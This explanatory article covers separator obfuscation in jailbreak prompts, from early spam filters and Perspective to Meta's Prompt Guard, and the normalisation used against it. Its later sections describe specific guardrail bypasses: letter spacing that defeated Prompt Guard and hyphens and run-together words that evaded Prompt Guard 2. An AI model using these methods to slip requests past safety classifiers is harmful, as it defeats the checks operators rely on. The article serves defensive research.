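# Separators and spacing in jailbreak prompts, and how text normalisation undoes them

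## How separators change what a model reads

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train such models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input written to get round those refusals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, meaning that the attacker is an ordinary user of the system and works only through what they type. Many jailbreaks depend on the content of the message, such as a role-play in which the model plays a character without rules. Separator obfuscation changes only the spelling. The user puts spaces, dots, underscores or other characters between the letters of a word so that software no longer recognises it but a reader still can. For example, "garden" becomes "g.arden", "g_a_r_d_e_n" or "g a r d e n".

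The literature has no settled name for splitting a word with separators. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) lists it as "token splitting", while NIST uses "payload splitting" and "token smuggling" for the wider practice of breaking a sensitive word into substrings.

### The guardrail and the model

A separator can affect both a language model and its guardrail, a separate filter that checks the model's inputs or outputs. Giarrusso and colleagues describe guardrails as safety layers around the core model; the detectors inside them are typically trained classifiers or language models tuned on safety data. These detectors only classify the text, while the language model has to interpret the request well enough to answer it.

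Inserting separators can only help an attacker if the guardrail fails to recognise a word that the model still understands. A guardrail that reads "g_a_r_d_e_n" as "garden" can stop the request as it would the plain version, and if the model cannot put the word back together, the request gets through but the answer is useless. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes this mismatch for ciphers and encodings, and suggests that it can arise because the guardrail learned from different data than the model behind it. The paper did not test separators, so its account applies to broken-up words only by analogy. Models can read some of these words, however, and in the tests reported in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026), models completed 30 to 60% of them.

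Some systems have no guardrail and rely on the model's own training to refuse. A jailbreak then works when the model can follow the request but does not refuse it. NIST calls this mismatched generalisation. The input falls outside the text on which developers trained the model to refuse, but within the much wider range of text from which the model learned its abilities. Adding a guardrail may not solve the problem, since NIST warns that detection systems can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

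These effects don't make spelling tricks especially powerful. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, and labelled the 1,364 conversations by technique. Encoding and obfuscation, the family that includes separators, succeeded in 13 of 139 conversations (9.4%), the lowest rate among seven families of technique and not far above the 6.4% for students who used no technique. The figure is only a rough guide to separators, because the family also includes misspellings, rare languages and encodings such as Base64, and most conversations mixed several techniques.

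### Tokens and byte-pair encoding

A keyword filter compares letters, so a filter that searches for "garden" misses "g.arden". Classifiers and language models are harder to reason about because they work on tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens and gives each one a number. The model uses that number to look up a row of learned values in a table (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025, *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*), and all its later computation starts from those rows. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

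A common word usually has its own token, which the model receives as one number. If the word is split, the model receives several different numbers instead, and nothing in them shows that together they spell the same word. The model must have learned that connection from its training text. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) makes the same point about whole words, noting that a model may have no information about which letters a token contains unless its training text let it infer them.

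Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), though Google's older models BERT and T5 use other methods. BPE began in 1994 as a way to compress data, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to words. The method starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for a number of rounds that the developer sets beforehand. This produces an ordered list of merges. To tokenise new text, the program splits it into characters and applies the merges in order. In the paper's example, a tokeniser trained on "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" splits "lower", which was not in its training text, into "low" and "er".

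A small example shows where separators interfere. Suppose the training text is thirteen words: "garden" four times, "car" and "ten" three times each, "garlic" twice and "den" once. The letters *a* and *r* are adjacent nine times, more often than any other pair, so they merge first. Four more rounds give the following list.

**An invented merge table (no real tokeniser uses it)**

| Merge | Pair | New symbol | Occurrences when it merges |
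|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a` + `r` | `ar` | 9 |
| 2 | `e` + `n` | `en` | 8 |
| 3 | `g` + `ar` | `gar` | 6 |
| 4 | `d` + `en` | `den` | 5 |
| 5 | `gar` + `den` | `garden` | 4 |

The invented tokeniser also splits the text at every space and discards the spaces before using the table. It then merges only within each piece. Sennrich and colleagues likewise excluded pairs that cross a word boundary.

The plain word "garden" starts as six characters. Merge 1 turns them into `g ar d e n`, merge 2 into `g ar d en`, merge 3 into `gar d en` and merge 4 into `gar den`. Merge 5 joins these into the single token `garden`.

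In "g.arden" a dot separates the *g* from the *a*. Merges 1 and 2 work as before and give `g . ar d en`. Merge 3 fails because it needs `g` directly next to `ar`. Merge 4 still produces `den`, but merge 5 fails because it needs `gar`, which merge 3 would have produced. The tokeniser stops at four tokens, `g . ar den`, instead of producing the single token for the word.

In "g_a_r_d_e_n", no two letters are adjacent, so none of the five merges applies and eleven tokens remain. Letter spacing, which puts a space after every letter as in "g a r d e n", also blocks all five merges. The tokeniser splits the text at the spaces before it applies the merge table, so each letter is alone in its piece with nothing to merge with. Li and colleagues say this early split is why a space inside a word is certain to disrupt its normal tokens.

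**What the invented tokeniser produces**

| Text | Tokens | Number of tokens | Merges blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| `garden` | `garden` | 1 | none |
| `g.arden` | `g` `.` `ar` `den` | 4 | 3 and 5 |
| `g_a_r_d_e_n` | `g` `_` `a` `_` `r` `_` `d` `_` `e` `_` `n` | 11 | all |
| `g a r d e n` | `g` `a` `r` `d` `e` `n` | 6 | all |
| `gar den` | `gar` `den` | 2 | 5 |

Real tokenisers also produce more tokens whenever text departs from ordinary writing. Zychlinski and Kainan took a 613-character passage, which GPT-4o's tokeniser splits into 128 tokens, and shifted every letter three places along the alphabet. The shifted passage was the same length but split into 294 tokens.

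Splitting text into more, shorter tokens can make a task easier for a model. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to count how often a letter occurs in random strings of *a*s and *b*s. They wrote the strings unbroken, with spaces between the letters, with a comma and a space between them, and with commas between letters in quotation marks. When the model reasoned step by step about strings of 10 to 20 letters, it counted the *a*s correctly 45.7% of the time in unbroken strings, 58.4% with spaces, 55.4% with commas and 96.8% with quotation marks and commas. At 30 to 40 letters, accuracy was 2.0% for unbroken strings and 56.1% with quotation marks and commas. The experiment did not test whether a model can recover the meaning of separated text, but it shows that separators can help a model identify individual letters.

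### Kinds of separator

The merges a separator blocks depend on its character type, because tokenisers have different rules for different types. Filters also vary their rules by character type.

Tokenisers differ in how they handle even ordinary spaces. Hugging Face, which publishes widely used tokeniser software, compares three of them in *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, part of its course, using "Hello, how are you?" with two spaces before the last word. BERT's tokeniser cuts at spaces and punctuation and ignores the extra space. GPT-2's cuts in the same places but keeps the spaces, so the extra one becomes a piece of its own. T5's also ignores the extra space but cuts only at spaces, so "you?" stays in one piece at this stage.

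GPT-2's tokenizer attaches each space to the word that follows it. A word is therefore encoded differently at the start of a text than after a space, according to a comment in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.tokenization_gpt2*. When a word's letters are spaced out, the pieces are *g*, then space-and-*a*, then space-and-*r*, and so on. These are the same pieces that would begin a new word in normal prose, not the bare letters shown in the invented example.

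GPT-2's tokeniser separates visible punctuation, such as the dot, hyphen or underscore, from letters. Its developers sorted characters into letters, digits, white space and everything else, and prevented merges between these categories, as Cassar explains in the blog post *Understanding Byte Pair Encoding*, which reprints the splitting pattern. The pattern separates each full stop in "My dog. Your dog." and splits "g.arden" into "g", "." and "arden" before any merging starts. T5's tokeniser, by contrast, does not split at the dot. Zhang and colleagues, who examined several tokenisers including GPT-4o's, report that separators such as spaces and commas often merge with the token before or after them. The model then receives a token for "letter plus separator", which may have been rare in its training data.

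Zhang and colleagues found that several separators in a row tend to merge with one another instead of with the letters, which stay in tokens of their own. The quotation marks and commas in their counting test worked this way. Under GPT-2's pattern, a run of dots forms one piece, so "g...arden" has no more pieces than "g.arden" before merging. Repetition can also defeat a filter, because a rule that deletes one dot between two letters will not repair a word with three.

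Tabs and non-breaking spaces both look like white space to a reader, and a non-breaking space usually looks identical to an ordinary one on screen, but software treats all three as different characters. GPT-2's pattern joins only an ordinary space to the word after it, so a single tab or non-breaking space between letters stays a separate piece. A filter that checks only for ordinary spaces will miss both.

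Zero-width characters are invisible, so a word like "garden" looks intact with a zero-width space in the middle, but a search for "garden" won't find it. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, does not count the zero-width space as white space, so GPT-2's pattern puts it in the same leftover category as punctuation. Karpathy and Turgutlu explain that modern BPE starts from bytes instead of characters, and that UTF-8, the usual encoding, uses one byte for an English letter and up to four for other characters. A dot takes one byte and a zero-width space takes three, so a tokeniser with no merge for those three bytes turns the invisible character into three tokens.

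The number of separators matters as much as the type. Full letter spacing destroys every multi-letter token in a word, but it is conspicuous, and if a whole sentence has single spaces throughout, the spaces between words look the same as the spaces within them. A partial split, such as "gar den", breaks the word in only one or a few places. It leaves long pieces that may be words themselves, as "gar" and "den" are, so neither a spelling check nor a count of single letters would detect the split. In the invented example, it blocks only one of the five merges, the one that makes "garden".

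### Where normalisation comes in

Text normalisation means rewriting different forms of the same text into one standard form before a program checks it; some papers call it canonicalisation or sanitisation. It fits naturally between the user and the guardrail, so that the guardrail classifies the standard form. The operator then has to decide whether the model should also receive the standard form or the user's original text. If the model receives the original, it and the guardrail are again working on different text. The tokeniser may also normalise the text. In the order given by Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, a normaliser cleans up the raw text, a pre-tokeniser cuts it into word-like pieces, the tokenising algorithm (BPE, for example) divides those into tokens, and a last step adds any special markers. Hugging Face's *Components* describes the normaliser as optional, and its settings vary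 between tokenisers. A guardrail and a model with different tokenisers may therefore process a separator differently even when both receive the same string.

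## Spam and hate-speech filters before chatbots

Spammers put separators inside words about twenty years before anyone tried the method on a chatbot. In *The Spammer's Compendium* (January 2003), Graham-Cumming described the tricks he had found while writing POPFile, a free spam filter. One, which he named "Lost in Space", turned "mortgage" into "M O R T G A G E", sometimes with asterisks or apostrophes in place of the spaces. Another hid an HTML comment in the middle of a word. E-mail programs do not display comments, so the reader saw an intact word, much as with a zero-width character today. Techdirt's *In Getting Through Filters, Spammers Forget The Real Goal* (October 2003) described junk between letters as a popular technique.

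Putting separators inside words worked because many filters judged a message by its words. A naive Bayes filter, the kind POPFile used, learns from sorted mail how often each word occurs in spam and in wanted messages, then combines those frequencies into a probability that a new message is spam. "Mortgage" might count heavily towards spam, but the filter has no record of "m-o-r-t-g-a-g-e". It can learn that spelling after a few examples, but by then the sender may have switched to another. American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* cites a web page's count of about 600 quintillion spellings of one drug name, including ones that use look-alike characters.

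### Restoring the word in spam e-mail

POPFile merged letters with common separators between them back into words. A partial split such as "gar den" has no row of single letters to merge, and deleting every space would run the whole message together. In *To think like a spammer*, a message to the developers of another filter, SpamBayes, Carlson (2002) had already recognised that the software would need a list of valid words. Each single letter either continues the previous word or starts a new one, so *n* letters allow about 2ⁿ readings, which is over a billion for thirty letters. Carlson proposed searching a tree of valid words to avoid trying every combination, but added that deliberate misspellings would still cause trouble.

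In 2005 Lee and Ng, in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, combined a tree of this kind with probabilities. A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves through states nobody can observe and produces visible symbols on the way. Here the hidden states are the letters that the sender meant, and the visible symbols are the characters in the e-mail. Lee and Ng arranged 45,475 English words in a tree with 110,919 states, in which words with the same beginning share a branch. The model moves down the tree letter by letter, and at the end of a word it goes back to the top for the next one. At each letter it can do one of several things:

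- produce the letter itself, or a character that looks or sounds like it
- stay where it is and produce an extra character, such as a dot or a space
- move on without producing anything, which accounts for a missing letter

Each of these has a probability. Lee and Ng took word frequencies from a large collection of e-mail and estimated the other probabilities from 160 lines of spam they had corrected by hand.

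The program decodes "gar den" by finding the path most likely to have produced those seven characters. One path spells "garden" and stays at the *r* for an extra step to produce the space. Another finishes the word "gar" and starts the word "den". The probabilities along a branch multiply to give the frequency of the whole word, so common words are more likely to be chosen. Suppose that "garden" makes up 100 of every million words, "den" 10 and "gar" 1 (the numbers are invented). The chance of "garden" is then 1 in 10,000, and that of "gar" followed by "den" is 1 in 100 billion. The single word is ten million times as likely, which easily outweighs the improbability of a stray space.

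The margin is much smaller when a split produces two common words. If "for" makes up 10,000 of every million words, "get" 1,000 and "forget" 100, then the chance of "for" followed by "get" is 1 in 100,000, and "forget" is only ten times as likely. Unless stray spaces are fairly frequent, the program will leave "for get" unchanged.

Lee and Ng tested the model on 606 lines of real spam containing 849 obfuscated words, and it restored 796 of them (93.8%). It restored 65 of the 68 words with added or missing spaces (95.6%). It also wrongly changed ordinary words that were not in its dictionary, such as "corvette" to "corbett" and "dieting" to "editing". Lee and Ng then added a component that accepts unknown words whose letter sequences are typical of English. Accuracy over all words, altered or not, rose from 94.5% to 95.6%, but accuracy on the obfuscated ones fell to 92.0% because the model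 accepted some misspellings as new words.

Speed was a bigger obstacle. The program finds the best path with the Viterbi algorithm, which reads the text one character at a time and keeps only the best path to each state. With so many states, the program processed about 10 characters a second, which Lee and Ng raised to 240 by dropping unlikely paths early. Slides on the website of Virus Bulletin, a computer-security publication, still rated the method very slow and poorly suited to company mail filters. In *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation*, Lee, Jeong and Choi later cut the number of states by grouping those that produce characters with the same probabilities.

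Lee and Ng had hoped that a filter could detect tampering in a message without decoding it. They trained a small classifier on features such as the number of unknown words and the number of symbols inside words. It classified 70% of test lines correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of the hidden Markov model reached 84%. Ordinary e-mail often looks obfuscated too, because it contains many typing errors, web addresses and emoticons.

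### The Perspective test and what came after

Filters for abusive comments had the same weakness. In early 2017 Google and its Jigsaw unit launched Perspective, a service that scores a comment's toxicity, meaning how likely its rudeness is to make people leave a discussion. On 24 February Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, altered nine rude sentences from Perspective's demonstration page. In six, they only added separators, either a dot inside one or two insulting words or spaces between all the letters of one word. Scores fell from between 79 and 91% to between 2 and 17%.

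Perspective seems to have relied heavily on individual words. A dot was enough to stop it from recognising the insulting word, but when Hosseini and colleagues instead added "not" to the nine sentences, so that they denied the insult, the scores stayed between 65 and 84%.

Nine hand-picked sentences cannot show how often the method would succeed. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, ran a larger test with 24 toxic comments, generating 1,000 variants of each at two levels of alteration. The variants used look-alike characters, separators and repeated letters, with separators making up about 30% of the edits. The average score fell to moderate or low toxicity, below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, for 18 of the 24 comments at the lighter level and 22 at the heavier level.

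Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano then put a repair step in front of Perspective. It searches the text for approximate matches to a list of toxic words and replaces each match with the plain spelling. This brought the average score to within 0.03 of the original for all but three comments at the lighter level and all but four at the heavier level. Processing took roughly twice as long. However, the list came from the same 24 comments, so it contained every word that needed repair, whereas an operator would have to guess the words in advance.

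Google had since updated Perspective. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) retested the 2017 sentences with the same alterations and got much higher scores.

**Perspective's toxicity scores for the six sentences altered only with separators**

| Alteration | Plain, 2017 | Altered, 2017 | Plain, 2018 | Altered, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dot in one word | 86% | 2% | 92% | 38% |
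| A dot in each of two words | 90% | 15% | 98% | 79% |
| A dot in each of two words | 91% | 11% | 97% | 53% |
| A dot in one word | 90% | 12% | 99% | 70% |
| A dot in one word | 80% | 13% | 96% | 64% |
| Spaces between all letters of one word | 79% | 17% | 90% | 78% |

The separators still lowered every score, but only one sentence fell below 40%, the threshold below which Perspective labelled a comment unlikely to seem toxic. These sentences were the published examples, which Google could have checked itself. Gröndahl and colleagues got all nine below 40% by removing the spaces between words and adding one friendly word.

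*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested Perspective on new sentences in December 2020, counting a sentence as detected if Perspective's score for attacks on a person's identity was over 50%. Perspective caught 89.5% of all the hateful sentences in the test, but only 74.0% of the 173 with spaces between the letters of a word and 80.1% of the 141 with a missing space between words. Letter spacing therefore still helped some hateful sentences avoid detection.

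The scores in the table show a clear improvement on separators. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports no significant improvement since the 2017 paper, but it studies negated insults.

Jigsaw also developed a model without a fixed vocabulary, partly because such vocabularies are vulnerable to misspelling and obfuscation. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model reads raw bytes and learns how to group them. It did better than the existing Perspective system on English comments with look-alike characters, at every level of alteration, but the researchers did not test separators. Jigsaw put the model into service in December 2021 for ten new languages and kept English on the old system.

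Perspective can be tested further only until the service ends after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the closure as a loss of measurement infrastructure for research.

### Splitting words and joining them

Nobody outside Google could look inside Perspective to see why separators worked. Gröndahl and colleagues could do that with published hate-speech classifiers, which they rebuilt from four earlier papers. Two of the seven classifiers work on characters, and their training data was a set of Wikipedia discussion comments, 13,590 with personal attacks and 102,274 without. The other five work on words and learned from Twitter. Their data came from three collections:

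- 24,783 tweets in three classes, with 1,430 hateful, 19,190 merely offensive and 4,163 ordinary (one classifier used all three classes and another merged the last two)
- 15,809 tweets, of which 5,013 were racist or sexist (two classifiers)
- 2,435 tweets about refugees and Muslims, of which 414 were hateful (one classifier)

A word-based classifier recognises only the words in its training data and treats everything else as unknown. If "garden" becomes "gar den", it usually gets two unknown words instead. The character-based classifiers count sequences of one to five characters. "Garden" contains 20 of these, from single letters up to "garde" and "arden". Splitting it into "gar" and "den" leaves 12 of the 20 for the classifier to use. Putting a space between every letter would leave only the six single letters.

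In one test, Gröndahl and colleagues split every content word in the hateful texts of each test set in two with a space at a random point. In another, they removed all spaces from those texts. They measured the results by F1 score, which combines the share of hateful texts that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and a classifier that catches no hateful texts scores 0.

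**F1 scores for hateful texts in the tests by Gröndahl and colleagues**

| Classifier | Plain text | Words split | Words split, after training on split words | All spaces removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Characters, neural network, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Words, logistic regression, three-class tweets | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
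| Words, neural network, same tweets in two classes | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Words, neural network, racist or sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Words, second type of neural network, same tweets | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Words, neural network, tweets on refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

Splitting words did not affect the character-based classifiers' scores, but it lowered the word-based classifiers' scores by between 0.28 and 0.61. Removing all spaces lowered scores further for both kinds. A word-based classifier treats a whole tweet without spaces as one unknown word, so it gives every such tweet the same label, which in practice was "not hateful". The character-based classifiers still had the letter sequences inside each word but lost every sequence that marks where a word begins or ends.

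Some of the gap between the two kinds of classifier may come from the data. The Wikipedia texts averaged 84 words and the tweets about 20, so a character-based classifier usually had more text to work with. Gröndahl and colleagues did not test these alterations on character-based classifiers trained on tweets. The difference in how the two kinds process a split word is still the most likely explanation for most of the gap.

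Gröndahl and colleagues tried two remedies for split words. One was to add a randomly split copy of every training text, which doubled the training data. This brought the word-based classifiers back to within 0.06 to 0.10 of their scores on plain text, but lowered the scores of the character-based ones by 0.04. The team had expected only a limited effect, because a word of *n* letters can split in *n* − 1 places, so a sentence of ten six-letter words has 5¹⁰ possible versions, or nearly ten million. However, a word-based classifier may not need to train on them all. "Garden" can only break into ten pieces, and a classifier that has learned that "gard" and "arden" belong to a certain kind of text can use them in any sentence. The training and test texts both had one split per word, so the result does not show whether the remedy would work against two splits or letter spacing.

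The other remedy was to delete every space from the training and test data. This turns both "the gar den is wet" and "the garden is wet" into "thegardeniswet", so the classifier has to give them the same score. An attacker therefore can't change the score by adding or removing spaces. The spaces have to be deleted from the training data too, because a classifier trained on normally spaced text and then given text without spaces is in the same situation that lowered the scores to 0.54 and 0.56.

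Without spaces, the classifier loses the position of word boundaries and can no longer distinguish the word "den" from the end of "garden", or "now here" from "no where". In this test, F1 scores fell only slightly, from 0.75 for both classifiers to 0.74 for the logistic regression and 0.72 for the neural network. Removing spaces works only for classifiers that read characters, because a word-based one would again treat each text as a single unknown word. It also leaves other separators in place. These classifiers remove punctuation in a separate step, and a filter that keeps dots or hyphens would need to handle them as well.

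Many later classifiers split text into tokens that can be parts of words, so they rarely encounter a wholly unknown token. Röttger and colleagues included two such classifiers, both based on BERT, in their 2020 test. These classifiers detected 75.5% and 65.5% of all the hateful sentences, but only 43.9% and 37.6% of those with spaces between the letters of a word. The tokeniser could represent the separated letters, but the classifiers had probably been trained on too few hateful examples written that way to recognise them.

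## Letter spacing against Meta's Prompt Guard

In July 2024 a security company found that letter spacing also defeated Prompt-Guard-86M, a guardrail for language models. Meta had released it that month alongside its Llama 3.1 models. Any developer could download the guardrail and run it in front of a chatbot or another application.

Prompt Guard sorts text into three classes, according to Meta's model card, *Prompt-Guard-86M*. A "jailbreak" explicitly tries to override a language model's instructions or safety training. An "injection" is any command that looks out of place, such as an instruction hidden in a web page that the model reads for a user. Everything else is labelled "benign", including attacks that the classifier does not recognise. Meta advised developers to block jailbreaks and injections in third-party material, but only jailbreaks in users' messages, because users normally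 give commands.

Meta built Prompt Guard by fine-tuning mDeBERTa-v3-base, a multilingual Microsoft model in the same family as BERT. Fine-tuning here meant training the existing model further on examples so that it could tell known attacks from harmless text. The classifier is very small for a language model, with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in its main layers and another 192 million in its embedding table, which holds a row of learned values for each token.

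In Meta's tests, Prompt Guard caught 97.5% of jailbreaks from a dataset it was not trained on, and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless texts. Meta also tested it on several languages and on instructions hidden in documents. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the release, concludes that the classifier generalises well to new kinds of text, but Meta's descriptions of the test sets do not mention altered spelling. Meta warned in the model card that attackers could use the published model to design inputs that mislead it.

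### The audit

Robust Intelligence published its audit, *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier*, on 29 July 2024. Because mDeBERTa and Prompt Guard were both public, the company could compare their embedding tables to see how much fine-tuning had changed each token's row. It used the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the change across all the values in a row. For example, if a row had only three values, and they went from 0.20, −0.10 and 0.40 to 0.23, −0.10 and 0.37, the changes would be 0.03, 0 and 0.03, and the mean absolute error would be 0.02.

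The average change across all the tokens the two models share was less than 0.0003. The rows for "poem", "passage" and "news" had changed much more. "Poem" appears in a known attack that asks a chatbot to repeat the word forever, which can make it output its training data. The rows for single English letters had hardly changed. Robust Intelligence took this to mean that Prompt Guard had learned little about separate letters during fine-tuning, and that an attack written in separate letters might get past it.

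To test this, the company took 450 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests, put spaces between the characters and removed the punctuation. Prompt Guard flagged all 450 original prompts but classified 449 of the altered ones (99.8%) as benign. The audit does not separate the effect of the spaces from that of the missing punctuation, but spacing alone can be enough. SC Media's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say* describes an unpunctuated prompt that Prompt Guard flagged until its letters were spaced.

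The perfect score on plain text is limited evidence of Prompt Guard's effectiveness. SC Media divides the 450 prompts into 433 injections and 17 jailbreaks. These are probably the labels Prompt Guard gave them, since SORRY-Bench consists of direct requests, not instructions hidden in documents. If so, a developer who followed Meta's advice for users' messages would have blocked only 17 of the 450, even without spacing. All the prompts were harmful, so the test also can't show whether Prompt Guard recognised the harm or flagged anything that looked like a command.

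The 99.8% figure is the rate of missed detections by Prompt Guard, not of harmful answers from a language model. Robust Intelligence states that language models understand the spaced text ("Yes, they do") but gives no further detail. SC Media reports that ChatGPT and Claude could both read a spaced request to reveal their hidden instructions, but refused it. The refusals are evidence that the models' own safeguards still worked. A model with weaker safeguards might have complied, but the audit reports no test of that.

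Later research supports the claim about understanding. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that many language models still performed well when invisible characters outnumbered visible ones several times over. This result concerns whether models can read such text, not whether they comply with harmful requests. The OECD's incident database entry on the Prompt Guard case, *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024), lists no actual harm.

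### What the embeddings explain

Robust Intelligence found a working method by comparing embeddings, which is some evidence for its explanation. But spammers had used letter spacing twenty years earlier without looking at embeddings, and two BERT classifiers had already missed more than half of the hateful sentences with spaced letters in the HateCheck test. Prompt Guard would probably have failed in the same way regardless of any changes to its embedding table.

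The comparison also covers only part of the classifier. Fine-tuning can change the main layers as well as the table, and the main layers combine the rows and produce the verdict. The classifier can therefore learn to flag a token while that token's row stays the same. A developer can even freeze the whole table during fine-tuning and still get a working classifier.

Small changes were normal, since the average was tiny and emojis and special characters had barely changed either. During fine-tuning, a token's embedding row changes mainly in response to texts that contain that token, and ordinary prose contains few single-letter tokens. The most likely reason for the unchanged rows is that Meta's training data contained few texts with spaced letters. That would also explain why the classifier missed the attacks, so the unchanged rows may be another result of this gap in the data rather than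 the cause of the failure.

One could distinguish between these explanations by fine-tuning mDeBERTa again on spaced attacks and spaced harmless texts, once with the table free to change and once with it frozen. If detection recovered both times, the unchanged rows were not the cause. The audit did not test this, but the word-based hate-speech classifiers of Gröndahl and colleagues regained most of their lost accuracy after training on split words, which suggests that the training data matters most.

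### Meta's repair

Robust Intelligence reported the problem to Meta and opened a public issue on GitHub. According to the original post, Meta was "actively working on a fix". Robust Intelligence has since become part of Cisco, and the later version of the post, Cisco's *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier*, reports that Meta fixed the problem, though neither version explains how.

The first repair seems to have been to clean the text before the classifier reads it. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, a software library's documentation page, describes a "hotfix" that removes spaces which break up larger tokens. This would turn "g a r d e n" back into "garden". Several functions in the library share names with those in Meta's sample code, so DragonHPC probably adapted Meta's tools.

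Cleaning the text outside the model helps only developers who add that step. The sample code on the first model card runs the classifier without it, and developers may still be using that version. Meta's Hugging Face listing for that version showed about 4.5 million downloads in September 2026, although downloads do not measure how many working systems depend on it.

Meta changed the tokeniser itself in Prompt Guard 2, which it released in April 2025 in 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions. The model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, describes a modified tokeniser meant to resist "fragmented tokens or inserted whitespace". The accompanying paper, *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), calls this a "tokenization fix".

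In Meta's tests, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5% of attacks and the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2%, with each classifier's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless English prompts. But Meta attributes this gain to a new training objective, not to the tokeniser, and the model card gives no separate score for text with inserted spaces.

Repeating the 2024 test on Prompt Guard 2 would not give a comparable figure. Meta dropped the injection label because it had proved "too broad to be useful", and the new models flag only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. They might therefore let through many of the 450 prompts even without letter spacing, since a harmful request need not include such an attempt.

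### Spaces, hyphens and joined words

*Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025), a blog post for the security company SpecterOps, describes how the new tokeniser normalises text. The normaliser shortens each run of spaces to one, applies NFKC (a Unicode standard form that maps compatible variants of a character to their plain equivalents) and then deletes all remaining spaces. The classifier therefore receives a sentence as one unbroken string.

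The tokeniser then has to find words in that string. It uses a method called Unigram, which scores each piece in its vocabulary by the logarithm of its probability. Instead of following a list of merges, it chooses the set of pieces with the highest total score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the tokeniser chooses "garden" over "gar" and "den" for the same reason as Lee and Ng's spam program.

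Deleting every space undoes letter spacing and partial splits made with ordinary spaces. Gröndahl and colleagues used the same remedy on their character-based classifiers. The loss of word boundaries is a drawback here too. The normaliser would treat some harmless text as follows.

**The effect of Prompt Guard 2's normaliser**

| Typed text | Text after normalisation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `g a r d e n` | `garden` | Repairs the word |
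| `gar den` | `garden` | Repairs the word |
| `gar-den` | `gar-den` | Leaves the hyphen in place |
| `to get her` | `together` | Turns three words into one |

The tokeniser makes such mistakes even in ordinary sentences. In one of Chester's unaltered test prompts, it split "in any" into "ina" and "ny". Prompt Guard 2 still rated that prompt 99.7% likely to be malicious, so a few wrong splits do no harm as long as the words the classifier relies on stay intact.

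The normaliser does not remove hyphens, so they can break up those words. Chester put hyphens inside the key words of a similar prompt, and Prompt Guard 2 rated it 98.9% likely to be benign. This prompt was also shorter than the original, so the comparison is imperfect, but a longer and more blatant hyphenated prompt also passed.

Chester also evaded the classifier without putting anything inside a word, by exploiting the deletion of spaces that Meta had introduced to stop another kind of evasion. Without spaces, some words run together so that the tokeniser splits them in the wrong places. The key words then disappear from the tokens, much as "her" disappears when "to get her" becomes "together". Many open language models, including Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, use BPE tokenisers that preserve spaces, so they receive the same prompt as normal words.

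These findings come from a handful of prompts, and Chester says he has no formula for prompts that the models behind the guardrail always accept. He expected OpenAI's o3 to have no trouble with hyphenated text, but doubted that anyone would use Prompt Guard to protect such a capable model. He thought companies were more likely to use it with small models they run themselves, which may be worse at reading broken words. One of the joined-word prompts worked on Qwen 2.5, whose written reasoning showed a correct reading of the request and a plan to comply. That prompt only asked for replies in an unusual spelling, so the result doesn't show that the model would give a harmful answer.

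In August 2026, Meta still presented Prompt Guard 2 as the current version and told developers to move to it (*Llama Prompt Guard 2*). Researchers have continued to test both generations. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, tested six guardrails, including Prompt Guard, with altered text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested Prompt Guard 2 on attacks with zero-width characters, look-alike characters and digits in place of letters. They counted an attack as successful if the detector let it through, whatever the language model did next. Their benchmark does not include letter spacing or hyphens, so it does not show whether Meta's change to the tokeniser stopped the 2024 method or whether Chester's hyphens would work more widely.

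## Guardrails compared on altered text

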